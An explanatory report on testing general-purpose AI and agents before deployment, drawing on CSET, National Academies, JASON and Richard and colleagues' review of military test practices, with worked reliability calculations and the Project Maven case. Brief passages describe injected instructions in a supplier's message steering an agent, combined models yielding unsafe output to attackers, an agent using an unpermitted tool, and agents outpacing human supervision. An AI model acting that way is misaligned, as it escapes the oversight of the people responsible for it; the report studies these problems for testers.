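# Testing general-purpose cognitive AI before deployment: what current methods can and cannot establish

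## What is cognitive AI, and how does it differ from a narrow system?

Cognitive AI is artificial intelligence built to reproduce broad abilities of human thought, such as reasoning, memory, planning and the transfer of learning from one task to another. The term has no standard definition, but people usually use it for general-purpose systems, in contrast to narrow ones. A narrow system does one specified task or a small set of them, such as reading number plates or flagging suspect card payments. A general-purpose system can do many tasks, including some that its developer never listed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), at the most general end of this scale, matches or exceeds people on most cognitive tasks, though definitions and thresholds vary by author.

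The distinction matters most to the people who decide whether a system is fit for use. A city that buys a number-plate reader can define a correct reading, photograph plates from the spot where the camera will hang, and count the errors. Nobody can define correct output in the same way for a system that accepts any request a person can phrase.

### One label, several meanings

The most explicit attempt to define cognitive AI comes from a 2023 study of Chinese research by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and two colleagues. They examined whether real science supported China's goal, declared in a 2017 government plan, of building AGI. In a note, they distinguish cognitive AI from the neighbouring field of brain-inspired AI. Brain-inspired AI borrows from neuroscience to make AI systems perform better,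 while cognitive AI aims directly at AGI by emulating human cognition, with or without drawing on neuroscience. By that definition, large language models, the systems behind chatbots, count as cognitive AI.

To find the relevant papers, the analysts sorted the field into a dozen categories. Four are mental faculties: perception, memory (recall of facts and episodes, not computer storage), awareness (including theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe) and sensemaking, their word for intuition, causal inference and common sense. Two concern learning. Pattern recognition learning includes learning from a single example or none, and the second category groups learning from rewards with planning and imagination. Embodiment covers robots and navigation. The remaining categories are affective computing (artificial emotion and the recognition of human emotion), brain-inspired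 AI, generative models, specialised hardware, and applications that keep a human in the loop, such as brain-computer interfaces.

The search found 850 papers, nearly all from 2018 to 2022, and 105 of them fell into more than one category. CSET concluded that the Chinese effort was genuine. The breadth of the list is more useful to a tester, since a chip, an emotion recogniser and a chatbot could all carry the label. The category's boundary is also unclear. The analysts chose papers by expert judgement, which they concede outsiders cannot reproduce. They included brain-inspired work, which their own note places outside the category, and gave generative models no special attention. A buyer therefore learns very little about what is inside a product from the label "cognitive AI".

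Other professions use "cognitive" differently. In the 2010s, IBM sold the technology of Watson, its question-answering system, as "cognitive computing". Engineers who study people and machines together use the term "joint cognitive system" for a person and a machine doing a job that neither could do alone. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, lists this as one of three categories of AI and gives a pilot and an aircraft as the example. The study places even this category within a "well-specified problem domain", so a system can be cognitive in the engineers' sense and still be narrow.

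The vocabulary around AGI is also unsettled. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) prefer "general artificial intelligence" because "AGI" has long been associated with emotion and consciousness, which a general system may not need. They note that translators render the standard Chinese term as artificial general intelligence, general artificial intelligence or general-purpose artificial intelligence, depending on context. An English reader may therefore not be able to tell whether a Chinese official is promising human-level AI or a versatile chatbot. Definitions are a problem in the United States too, where a Col. Faber told The Washington Times (2024) that researchers had never adequately defined the "general purpose thinking machine" and so worked on narrower tasks such as image recognition.

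### Three routes to generality

The oldest approach is the cognitive architecture, a set of memories, goals and decision rules that stays the same for every task, while the knowledge for each task is added separately. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began one of the best known, Soar, at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. Soar keeps the current situation and its goals in a working memory and stores much of its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. On each cycle, the rules that match the situation propose actions and generate preferences among them, and a decision procedure picks one. If the preferences do not determine a choice, Soar reaches an "impasse" and sets up a subgoal of resolving it. When it succeeds, it condenses the steps into a new rule that can prevent the same impasse from recurring.

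ACT-R, which John Anderson developed at the same university, is intended more as a model of human psychology. Separate modules handle vision, hand movements, factual memory and the current goal, and one rule at a time acts on what the modules present. Every stored fact has an activation level that rises with use and fades with time. The base level of activation is B = ln(Σ t_j^(−d)), where t_j is the time since the j-th use and d, the rate of decay, is usually 0.5. Activation predicts how long recall will take and how often it will fail, so researchers can compare a model's timing and mistakes with those of people.

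Architectures of this kind appeal to testers because the working memory can be inspected and the current goal read directly. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI that runs on human-written rules as "just software" that can be tested like any other. Soar no longer fits that description when its learning is switched on, because it then generates some of its own rules.

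Researchers in brain-inspired AI start from the cell. An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, z = Σ w_i x_i + b, and typically outputs the larger of z and zero. In a spiking neural network, a neuron instead accumulates input until it crosses a threshold and then sends a pulse, so timing carries information. A connection between two neurons can strengthen or weaken depending on which fired first. Hannas and colleagues report that Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is building a general AI platform on such networks. His colleagues Xu Bo and Pu Muming hope that such learning rules could improve or replace backpropagation, the computationally intensive procedure developers now use to adjust the weights of most networks.

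Embodied AI often appears alongside this work, but it rests on a separate idea. It holds that a system should learn from the consequences of its own movements, in a robot or a simulated world, rather than from text. Huang Tiejun, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, sees three paths to general AI: models that rely on large amounts of data and computing power, embodied models, and brain emulation. He wants to combine them.

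Most companies have taken that third path. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. In a language model the data is mostly text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words). Given the tokens x_1 to x_t, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t), the probability of the token that followed in the text. Developers then train the model on answers that people have rated and on problems with checkable solutions, until it follows instructions.

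An agent is a model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. The surrounding software, or harness, gives the model the goal and a record of events so far. The model produces text, and the harness treats part of that text as a command, runs a search or a program, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This continues until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit. The agent's memory is largely text in the record or in files. No component is labelled "goal", but a developer who adds a planner and a notes file has built something like a cognitive architecture around a language model.

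### The dispute over language models

Many of China's leading AI scientists doubt that language models alone will reach general intelligence. In statements that Hannas and colleagues collected, Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compares the achievements of Chinese language models to climbing Everest when the aim is to reach the moon. He argues that the models have no cognitive architecture and cannot reason causally or mathematically. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, says they need too much data and computing power, tend to lose old knowledge when they acquire new knowledge, and do not detect their own errors. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University thinks they do not truly understand the physical world.

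Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, takes the opposite view, which he credits to an intuition of his former student Ilya Sutskever. They think a model that predicts the next symbol well enough is already reasoning, because the brain plausibly learns by prediction too, and that greater scale will fix some of the remaining faults. They could cite the theory-of-mind tests on which GPT-4 did better than its predecessors. Others, including the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, take a middle position and expect language models to be one component of a larger system.

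Hannas and colleagues side largely with the critics. They argue that language models have no part explicitly meant to reason or to separate facts from plausible guesses, so their design leads them to invent answers. To show that the doubts go beyond public statements, they searched for Chinese papers on language models and general AI, kept 63 and singled out 24 that address the models' defects. These papers show that some researchers share the concern, but not how common it is, because the team searched for papers on this subject and then chose the examples.

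Companies that sell language models have a reason to say they will lead to AGI, and Zhu has a reason to say they won't, since he founded an institute on that premise. Tang Jie's opinion perhaps deserves more weight than either. He has designed several language models, founded the company Zhipu, and thinks that scaling has a long way to go, but he still holds that human-level AI requires models "embodied in the world".

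The critics were also judging models from 2024 and earlier. Current models are far better at mathematics and multi-step reasoning, so the failures the critics listed are a poor guide to what a 2026 system will get wrong. Their complaint about mechanism holds up better. A tester can inspect a rule in Soar, but can still find and inspect only fragments of the reasoning process in a language model, and so has to rely mainly on watching what the system does.

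### From the JASON report to current systems

*Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gave the US defence department an early version of the distinction between narrow and general AI. The report, by JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, describes AI as "oriented around specific tasks" and AGI as the pursuit of general cognitive abilities. It describes AGI as a small research area with more publicity than results.

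The JASON panel saw a revolution in AI but no sign of one in AGI, and its best evidence came from games. When the Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, a newspaper predicted that a machine victory at Go would show artificial intelligence becoming as good as the real thing. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with a mixture of neural networks, search and reinforcement learning, but JASON judged that it had done so without any breakthrough in general machine cognition.

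The panel's account is now out of date, as one of its own examples shows. The panel included a photograph with an accordion player in it and observed that no machine of the day could discuss whether a bystander would put money in his tip bag, though it allowed that a large enough data set might change this. Models that accept images as well as text now discuss such questions routinely. General-purpose systems also write and run software, search and summarise documents, operate other programs and work for hours on a task with little supervision.

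An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to use the phrase "super intelligence" in its communications, according to the agency's web page *Super intelligence*. NIST applies the phrase to everything from scientific machine-learning models to agents, so testers cannot infer from it how capable a given system is.

Guidance for testers has lagged behind the systems they test. In 2023 the National Academies excluded AGI from their study, although they listed foundation models among the trends that would affect testing. The Department of Defense left problems specific to generative AI to later editions of its 2025 guidebook.

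### A vehicle detector and a logistics assistant

Suppose an army buys two systems. One marks the vehicles in aerial images. The other is an agent that plans logistics operations: an officer asks it to get a field hospital to a port by a certain date, and it reads stock lists and road reports, drafts a movement plan and arranges transport. The second system is general because of the requests it accepts and the means it may choose, not because it handles logistics. Logistics software can also be narrow. The National Academies mention logistics systems alongside Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse imagery, as software for well-specified problems, and they consider a simple route-planning algorithm straightforward to prove correct.

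The detector's task can be specified in a page. People can mark the vehicles in each image, and the developer can train and score the system on those marks. Planning a hospital move has no agreed correct answer, because one plan may be faster while another still works if a bridge is lost, and two experienced officers may disagree about which is better. Next week the officer may ask the assistant to draft a contract or explain a customs rule, tasks that no one listed at the time of purchase. In Zhu Songchun's scheme, as Hannas and colleagues summarise it, a general AI must manage unlimited tasks, including ones that nobody defined beforehand.

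Inputs differ in a similar way. The detector receives images from known sensors, and the army can state the altitudes, seasons and terrain it expects. The National Academies say that each example in the data behind such a system should be a legitimate input, and that the examples together should cover the range of inputs the system will receive. They say coverage is much harder to achieve, even for images. The assistant takes in e-mails, spreadsheets, scanned forms, the output of other programs and its own earlier notes. Some of that text comes from strangers, and a sentence in a supplier's message can change what the assistant does next.

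A detector usually stays the same after testing. If its accuracy falls, the developer retrains it and testers examine the new version. Some systems keep learning in service, which the National Academies find especially vexing because the system under test keeps changing. The assistant poses a similar but less obvious problem, even if its weights never change. If it stores on Monday that a certain depot is unreliable, it can produce a different plan on Thursday from the same request. A test run with an empty memory would not cover that case.

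The detector also has no intermediate goals to choose, whereas the assistant has to come up with its own, such as finding out which bridges can bear the load, securing fuel, and asking for an extra escort. An officer who approved the final goal has not approved each of these. JASON warned that "autonomy" conflates freedom of will with the ability to follow complicated rules without supervision. The assistant falls somewhere between the two, since a person sets its purpose but it chooses the steps itself. Zhu goes further and wants general systems to generate their own tasks.

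Freedom to act depends largely on the permissions that people grant. The detector passes its boxes to an analyst. The assistant might only draft a plan for someone to sign, or it might be allowed to book lorries and send orders. The same model would carry quite different risks in each case. A narrow system can also have freedom to act. The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot that JASON described, is narrow, but it challenges people for a spoken password and can shoot those who do not give it. A general chatbot without tools can act only through the people who read its answers. Testers who know only that a system is "general" still need to find out what it remembers and what it is allowed to do.

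### Who tests, and what they mean by testing

Test and evaluation means running trials of a system and judging from the results whether it is fit for a stated use. Verification checks that the system meets its written specification, while validation checks that it meets the real need in its real setting. If the specification requires a vehicle detector to find nine in ten lorries at a given image resolution, testers can verify this by counting hits and misses. To validate the detector, they would check whether analysts who use it locate convoys sooner, which may not happen even if it meets the specification. Validating a test method means showing that its results predict what people use them to predict.

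In a passage that the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, JASON doubted that engineers could readily apply software verification and validation even to the neural networks of its day. For the logistics assistant, the first obstacle comes before verification, because someone has to write the specification.

Military test organisations have the longest testing tradition. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, describes test and evaluation as part of the engineering process that gives forces enough confidence to operate a system in complex environments. Developmental testers work with the builders to check the system against specifications, while operational testers have typical users try it under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.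 Practice has been less consistent, and in 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force had largely relied on ad hoc processes to test its AI. The Pentagon now wants a system that would assess new models against mission benchmarks as they are released, according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). It also wants to know whether people and AI together do better than either alone.

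Standards bodies write measurement methods and guidelines, and some also run tests. NIST has evaluated face recognition software for years, and the National Academies counted more than 300 companies and other entities involved in those evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes NIST's newest programme, which offers developers voluntary tests on data their models have not seen, beginning with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

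Government AI institutes are a newer kind of tester and focus on the most capable general models. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. Recent NIST pages list a centre with "super intelligence" in its name, which is apparently the same body. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has also agreed with three developers to test models before deployment. Britain has its AI Security Institute, and both countries belong to a ten-member international network that publishes shared practices and open questions. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* introduces them.

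Developers employ their own evaluators, who see a model first and have the fullest access to it, but who work for the company that wants to sell it. Some developers also invite outside organisations to test it.

Academic measurement researchers build many of the public tests and study what the scores mean. The ImageNet challenge, an annual object recognition contest held from 2010 to 2017, shows why scores need interpreting. Its organisers withheld the answers to the test images and scored entries on their own server. In 2015, a neural network failed to give the right label in five guesses on 4.94 percent of images, compared with a human figure of 5.1 percent, according to the National Academies. Whether the lower error rate on that data set meant the network could see as well as a person is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure.

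## How do testers approve a narrow system, and what fails when the system is general?

Testers approve a narrow system by turning a need into a measurable target, testing the system in a sample of the conditions it will meet, and arguing that the sample represents the rest. A city can approve a number-plate reader this way, and an army can approve a vehicle detector. A general system is often just as easy to test, but it is much harder to say what a good result proves.

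### From a requirement to a fielding decision

An army that buys the vehicle detector wants its analysts to find convoys sooner. Nobody can test that goal directly, so someone has to write a requirement with a measurable threshold, such as nine in ten lorries found and no more than one false alarm per ten images. The requirement also states the operating conditions, such as daylight, a particular camera and altitudes between 1,000 and 5,000 metres. According to the National Academies, the US Air Force office that manages a programme records the thresholds in a test and evaluation master plan, along with the criteria for judging results and the points at which someone must decide whether to continue.

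The army cannot photograph every lorry on every road, so its testers choose a sample. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ways of choosing one. In equivalence partitioning, testers sort inputs into classes whose members should all produce the same kind of behaviour, then try one member of each. They can also concentrate on the edges of a class, such as the lowest and highest permitted altitudes, or use combinatorial designs, which cover the interactions among a few factors at a time.

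For a system that learned from examples, the basic sample is a holdout set, which is data with known answers that the developer kept out of training. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works well for task-specific AI. The developer trained the model on a defined task, so evaluators know what to measure and can state which inputs the model will receive. A second team with the same data and metrics can reproduce the result.

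Developmental testers test components first, then the assembled system. If a narrow system, such as a detector, misses its threshold, the engineers have to change it. If it passes, it goes to the operational testers and their analysts. If it fails there, it returns to developmental testing. The Air Force has traditionally kept the two phases separate for aircraft, and it clears a system for fielding only after the operational phase. A regular unit then has to show that it can use the system effectively, and full capability may follow several years later.

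The official who decides whether to field a system weighs its test results alongside operational need, cost and schedule. Richard and colleagues describe the reasoning behind such a decision as an assurance case, which consists of a claim, evidence and an argument that connects them. The claim might be that the detector will find nine in ten lorries in a certain region, and the evidence might be its score on 2,000 marked images. The argument has to establish that those images resemble what the camera will record there. If the army took all of them in summer and plans to fight in snow, even an accurate score may not support the claim.

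### Project Maven

The Pentagon's Project Maven followed much of this sequence for a narrow AI system, but it had to improvise the requirement and the final decision. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, set it up in April 2017, initially to speed up the analysis of drone video. The team bought commercial algorithms that detect, classify and track objects, and had them trained on military data. According to the National Academies, the first staff had no experience of testing AI and no department-wide guide. They relied on the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Army and Air Force research laboratories, and companies that had already deployed AI models.

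To find a requirement, the team searched the Pentagon's databases of approved military needs for requests that computer vision could meet. It then wrote testable performance measures for each algorithm. Two of these were precision, the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the model finds. If test footage contains 200 lorries and a model draws 190 boxes, 171 of them on lorries, its precision is 171/190, or 90 percent, and its recall is 171/200, or 85.5 percent. The F-score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 87.7 percent here.

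A model's box rarely fits a lorry exactly, so testers also need a rule for what counts as a correct detection. They divide the area of overlap between the model's box and the human's box by the total area the two boxes cover, and accept the detection if this ratio exceeds a chosen value, often 0.5. The National Academies reasonably call the ratio more of a parameter than a metric, since a stricter value lowers the precision and recall of the same model on the same footage.

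Vendors supplied their own test results, but Maven also required tests on data the vendors had never seen. This protects against a developer who tunes a model to the test. However, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out that having one organisation develop a system and another test it makes many research methods for testing AI inadequate for defence programmes.

After checking the data and testing each model, the Maven team tried the models in an integration laboratory and then on live flights. There was no formal requirement for model performance, so acceptance depended mainly on the team and the users agreeing that a model had performed adequately under operational conditions, compared with existing non-AI methods. The National Academies recommend this flexible approach but concede that it can lead to specifications that are too broad or that differ from what users need. They also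 see a risk in rigid requirements, since a narrowly written criterion could lead a buyer to reject a system that did better than expected.

The Maven agreement was a stronger standard than it may appear, because its users knew the job, could look at the video themselves and had an older method for comparison. Updates were also manageable. The team decided how much to retest based on how much the vendor had changed, and later versions mostly needed shorter tests than the first few.

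The National Academies nevertheless concluded that the traditional sequence fails for AI, even for narrow systems like this one. They considered it certain that a deployed model would meet conditions absent from its training data, so developers would have to retrain it and testers retest it in service. They therefore found no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI. In one of their examples, a system estimates weather radar images for places without radar, and engineers had to retune and retrain it for different parts of the world. The engineers could at least name what had changed, collect data from the new region and repeat the same test.

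### What a clean test record proves

The number of trials a tester needs depends on how reliable the system must be and how sure the tester wants to be. The calculation is simplest when the system never fails during the test.

Let p be the probability that the system succeeds on one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is pⁿ. Now suppose the system is worse than it should be, so that p is below the required reliability R. The probability that it passes every trial anyway is then less than Rⁿ. A tester who wants confidence C chooses n large enough to keep that probability at or below 1 − C:

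Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because R is less than one, ln(R) is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = −2.9957 / −0.01005 ≈ 298.07, rounded up). At the same confidence, 99.9 percent reliability requires 2,995 trials and 99.99 percent requires 29,956, so each additional nine requires about ten times as many.

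The 95 percent confidence figure means that a system below the required reliability would pass the test less than 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that a system that passed is good enough, which also depends on how plausible that was before the test. Even a system that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time has only a 74 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To allow one failure at the same reliability and confidence, testers need 473 trials.

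This calculation suits failures that must be rare, such as a logistics assistant sending a loaded convoy over a bridge too weak to carry it. Testers would not use it for a detector that may miss one lorry in ten, because the specification already allows those failures.

The arithmetic is exact, but applying it to a system in service requires four assumptions. The trials must be independent, and they must come from the conditions of use, in roughly the proportions that occur there. The system in service must be the one that was tested, unchanged, and someone must be able to tell a success from a failure. A detector with frozen weights, a known camera and an accurately labelled set of images can come close to meeting all four.

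### Why 299 successes mean less for a general system

The army can list hospital moves, fuel deliveries and a few dozen other jobs for the logistics assistant and test it on each, but the list will never be complete. Testers learn very little about how the assistant will handle contracts or customs rules from its error-free work on transport requests.

Sorting requests into classes does not solve this, because a tester may not know which differences matter. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes new tasks for military units. One proposal moves a maintenance unit from one support area to another. Another removes the unit that protects the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a tester might put them in one class and try only the harmless one. The tester can split the class after noticing the difference, but the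 agent can combine units, times and places in ways that nobody has thought to put in separate classes.

Even with a complete list of tasks, testers would still need to know how often each one comes up. Suppose the assistant gets 0.1 percent of transport requests wrong and 10 percent of customs questions. If customs questions make up one request in a hundred, its overall error rate is 0.2 percent. If officers find it useful and customs questions rise to three in ten, the error rate rises to 3.1 percent, even though the assistant hasn't changed. Users of a general system tend to discover uses as they go, so predicting the mix of requests before deployment is mostly guesswork.

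The assistant also finds some of its own inputs. If testers close a road to see how the assistant changes its plan, it may also consult different sources. The testers then cannot tell how much of the change came from the closure and how much from the new sources. Checking the format of incoming text helps little because a well-formed document can contain an instruction that the model follows.

Test results may not be independent even when the tasks are well known. An agent works in a sequence of steps, and an early choice affects every later one. Richard and colleagues cite research showing that language models can give different results on repeated runs, even with settings that users expect to remove the variation. Testers therefore have to repeat each scenario, but repeated runs don't substitute for new scenarios. Suppose a team runs 30 scenarios ten times each and sees 300 successes. If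 the runs of each scenario always succeed or fail together, the team has only 30 independent observations, which support a reliability of about 90 percent rather than 99.

If the testers let the assistant keep its notes between trials, an early trial can influence a later one. Wiping the notes after each trial makes the trials closer to independent, but the testers are then testing the assistant without the notes it will have once deployed.

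Those notes also undermine the assumption that the system stays the same. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch to the next. The picture mixes the agent's own inferences with observations, without marking which is which, and affects what the agent does later. No one has installed a new version, so under current practice nothing prompts a new test.

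Declared updates are easier to notice but can be slow to test. If a logistics officer needs an hour to judge each plan, 299 plans take about seven and a half working weeks, and 2,995 take nearly a year and a half. If the supplier replaces the model every few months, the larger test could easily become obsolete before anyone finishes it. Maven's testers could shorten later tests because they knew roughly what each vendor had changed, but a new version of a general model may behave differently on tasks with no obvious connection to the reason for the update.

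The plans are also hard to judge. Software testers call whatever separates correct results from incorrect ones an "oracle". The detector's oracle is the set of boxes that people drew, but a hospital move has many acceptable plans and no oracle that every officer would accept. A grader who looks only at the plan will also miss cases where the agent reached an acceptable plan after using a tool it had no permission to use.

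Some developers save much labour by having another language model judge the record of each run, but these judges make mistakes. Richard and colleagues report that, in the first benchmark to compare such judges with expert annotations, none did well on every type of task. In other work, judges gave different verdicts when the grading instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. Such errors weaken the calculations above. If a judge misses half of all failures at random, 299 runs that it passes support a reliability of only 98 percent.

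When the assistant fails, testers may not be able to tell which part caused the failure. One company may have supplied the base model and another adapted it, and the army has added tools and instructions. Wang and colleagues observe that a company can adapt a base model without knowing how its builders made it, and the builders may not know what the company will use it for. If the assistant reports a road that doesn't exist, the fault might come from the base model, the adaptation, a stale map or a note the assistant wrote last week. Testers can see from the logs which of these it used before the error, but not which one caused it. Conventionally, a system that fails an operational test goes back to the engineers, but here they cannot be sure what to repair or which earlier tests to repeat.

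The National Academies identified part of this problem in 2023, when they found no metrics for how large foundation models affect the applications people build from them. They also noted that the effect of a hallucination, an output that is nonsensical or inconsistent with the input, depends on the task. For example, an invented road is harmless in a short story but could strand a convoy. They described models that combine several kinds of data as only just appearing. That description is now out of date, and models that also take in images and sound give testers more to cover.

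### Ten factors with five settings each

The detector, too, could face far more conditions than anyone can test. Suppose its performance depends on ten factors: altitude, viewing angle, time of day, season, terrain, cloud, vehicle type, camouflage, speed and image compression. If testers allow five settings for each, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one trial a second, testing them all would take 113 days. Adding an eleventh factor with five settings would increase that to about a year and a half.

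Pairwise designs need far fewer trials because they cover every combination of settings for any two factors, rather than for all ten together. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of settings, which makes 1,125 combinations to cover. Each trial covers 45 of them, one for each pair, so at least 25 trials are needed, and 50 are enough. If the detector always fails on camouflaged vehicles in snow, one of those trials will reveal it.

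A pairwise suite may well miss a fault that appears only when three settings occur together, such as a detector failure limited to camouflaged vehicles in snow at dusk. The ten factors form 120 groups of three, each with 125 combinations of settings, for 15,000 in all. Fifty trials can cover at most 6,000 of these, so at least 60 percent never occur in the test. To cover all 15,000, testers need at least 125 trials, and usually more.

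A pairwise suite also cannot show how often the system will fail in service. Its trials cover the settings evenly, whether a combination is rare or common in service, so they are not a sample of use and the formula for clean trials does not apply to them. If the system's behaviour varies from run to run, one success per combination is also weak evidence that the combination works. Supporting 99 percent reliability for each of the 50 combinations separately would take 299 clean runs of each, or 14,950 in total.

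These designs work for conventional software when most faults involve only a few factors. Richard and colleagues warn that nobody has validated this premise for agents. Testers must also list the factors and their settings before they can use these designs, which is harder for a general system. They can do this for cloud and altitude, but it is not clear what the five settings of "what the officer asks for" or "what the assistant remembers" would be. The order of events can also matter, and a table of settings omits it unless someone adds it.

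### Eight assumptions behind 240 test practices

Richard and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of how conventional testing applies to AI agents. They extracted 240 distinct practices from 26 documents on the testing, assurance or certification of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO. The practices covered three stages of a system's life cycle and eight aspects of the system, including basic performance, security and teamwork with people. The team also interviewed a dozen specialists in July and August 2026.

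The researchers examined these practices against seven properties of agents. An agent can keep a memory across sessions, adjust its priorities, connect to a growing set of tools, invent new actions, choose its own sources of information, accumulate random variation over many steps, and delegate work to other agents. The researchers identified what each practice assumes about the system under test, counting an assumption only if the description of the method stated or directly implied it. They found eight such assumptions and judged that the properties of agents weaken all of them.

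| Assumption | What testers rely on | Why an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can divide the relevant behaviour into classes and sample from each | It builds new actions and long sequences of steps as it runs |
| Specifiable inputs | They know the inputs when they design the test | It chooses sources and retrieves outside text during the run |
| Fixed connections | The set of tools, services and platforms is settled before deployment | Tools and further agents can join later |
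| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Early variation carries through later steps |
| Current evidence | Results hold until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour without a new version |
| Stable objective | The goal stays the same from test design through to use | It reorders priorities and sets its own subgoals |
| Composability | Tests of components are a guide to the assembled system | Agents pass one another free text, with no fixed specification |
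| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the time and authority to stop it | It can change, delegate and act faster than the person can follow |

Testers cannot easily check that an agent's objective is stable. An agent may change its priorities in response to new intelligence, as its users want, or because it has misread the commander's intent. The researchers point out that both causes can produce the same output, and that testers have no accepted criterion for telling them apart.

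Composability saves conventional testers effort. If the parts passed their own tests, the test of the whole can concentrate on the connections between them. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two language models each complied with less than 3 percent of an attacker's requests for unsafe output. By combining the two, the attacker succeeded 43 percent of the time. The experiment tested a deliberate attack, not a military team of agents, so the figures do not carry over to such teams, but it shows that components can be safe separately and still be unsafe in combination. Testing only the whole system also has limits. In another study the researchers cite, the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

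The team then derived ten claims that a tester might try to support and looked for methods that could supply the evidence. They did this for all the assumptions except supervisability, which would need experiments with human operators. They conclude that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim about how a whole system will behave, but that four narrower kinds of claim remain possible if the methods mature:

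- The agent is fit for a limited role in stated conditions. The army might approve the logistics assistant to draft road moves within one country, and nothing else.
- Testers can recognise an unsafe or invalid course of action even when the final answer looks acceptable, because they examine the steps as well as the result.
- Software checks certain high-consequence actions against explicit rules before the agent can carry them out. It might block any order for transport that lacks an officer's signature.
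- Testers have measured how much the agent's behaviour varies from run to run and can show that it stays within a declared range.

Their other claims cover tracing a change in behaviour to its cause, spreading a correction through everything that depends on it, and finding where a failure started among several agents. For these, the researchers list promising methods but also large gaps. Methods for detecting behaviour that emerges only when agents are combined rely on thresholds that nobody has validated.

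The conclusion depends heavily on the condition "if the methods mature." Many of the candidate methods come from preprints, and no one has validated them in military command. The researchers tested no agents and inferred the strain on each assumption from descriptions of agents and test methods. They read only public documents and chose their interviewees through personal contacts. Their list of assumptions is the better-supported part of the work because anyone can compare it with a test manual. Only trials can show how much a broken assumption would distort an actual verdict.

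### Testing abilities instead of tasks

If nobody can list the tasks a system will face, testers can try to measure the abilities behind them. An assistant that reasons well, understands language and follows instructions should be able to handle a request nobody foresaw. Most public tests of general models rely on some version of this idea.

When a model is trained to predict words, it is not obvious what a test of its usefulness should measure. Evaluators choose broad abilities, such as reasoning or linguistic understanding, and write questions to test them, often multiple-choice ones. They then treat the scores as evidence of how the model would do on other tasks that require the same ability. Wang and colleagues call the link between such abilities and performance on particular real tasks "often quite tenuous", because the questions seldom resemble what people use the models for.

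The logistics assistant might earn a high reasoning score on puzzles that state every relevant fact. To plan a hospital move, it must notice that a road report is three weeks old and ask someone about it. A model could excel at the puzzles and still miss such a problem. The puzzles may also lack construct validity as a test of reasoning, but even a perfect measure of reasoning would not cover the maps, permissions and officers involved in the move.

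Wang and colleagues base this on earlier critiques of benchmarks. They did not measure how well scores predict results at work, which probably varies by task. Newer tests also have agents use tools over many steps, which partly answers the complaint about multiple-choice questions. Their argument is still right about the burden of proof, because a buyer who wants to rely on an ability score needs evidence beyond the score itself that it predicts success at the buyer's own task.

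They propose that regulators concentrate on particular uses and their effects rather than on the model. Testers could do the same by treating the assistant's drafting of road moves as a system in its own right. They would again have a defined task and a set of inputs they can describe, but the buyer would lose the generality they were paying for, at least until someone tests the next use.

### The comparison with people and ordinary software

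This may seem to hold AI to an unfair standard. Nobody tests a word processor with every possible document, and a driving examiner spends less than an hour with a candidate who may then drive for fifty years. Employers hire people for jobs that no one can fully describe, even though people have memories, change their minds and give different answers on different days.

Conventional testers do not test even narrow systems exhaustively, so it is unreasonable to demand exhaustive testing of general ones. Richard and colleagues accept that tests can reveal faults but never prove their absence, and that choosing a small set of trials is part of the discipline. Those trials can represent the full range of a system's behaviour only if that behaviour has enough structure, and the behaviour of a general system often does not.

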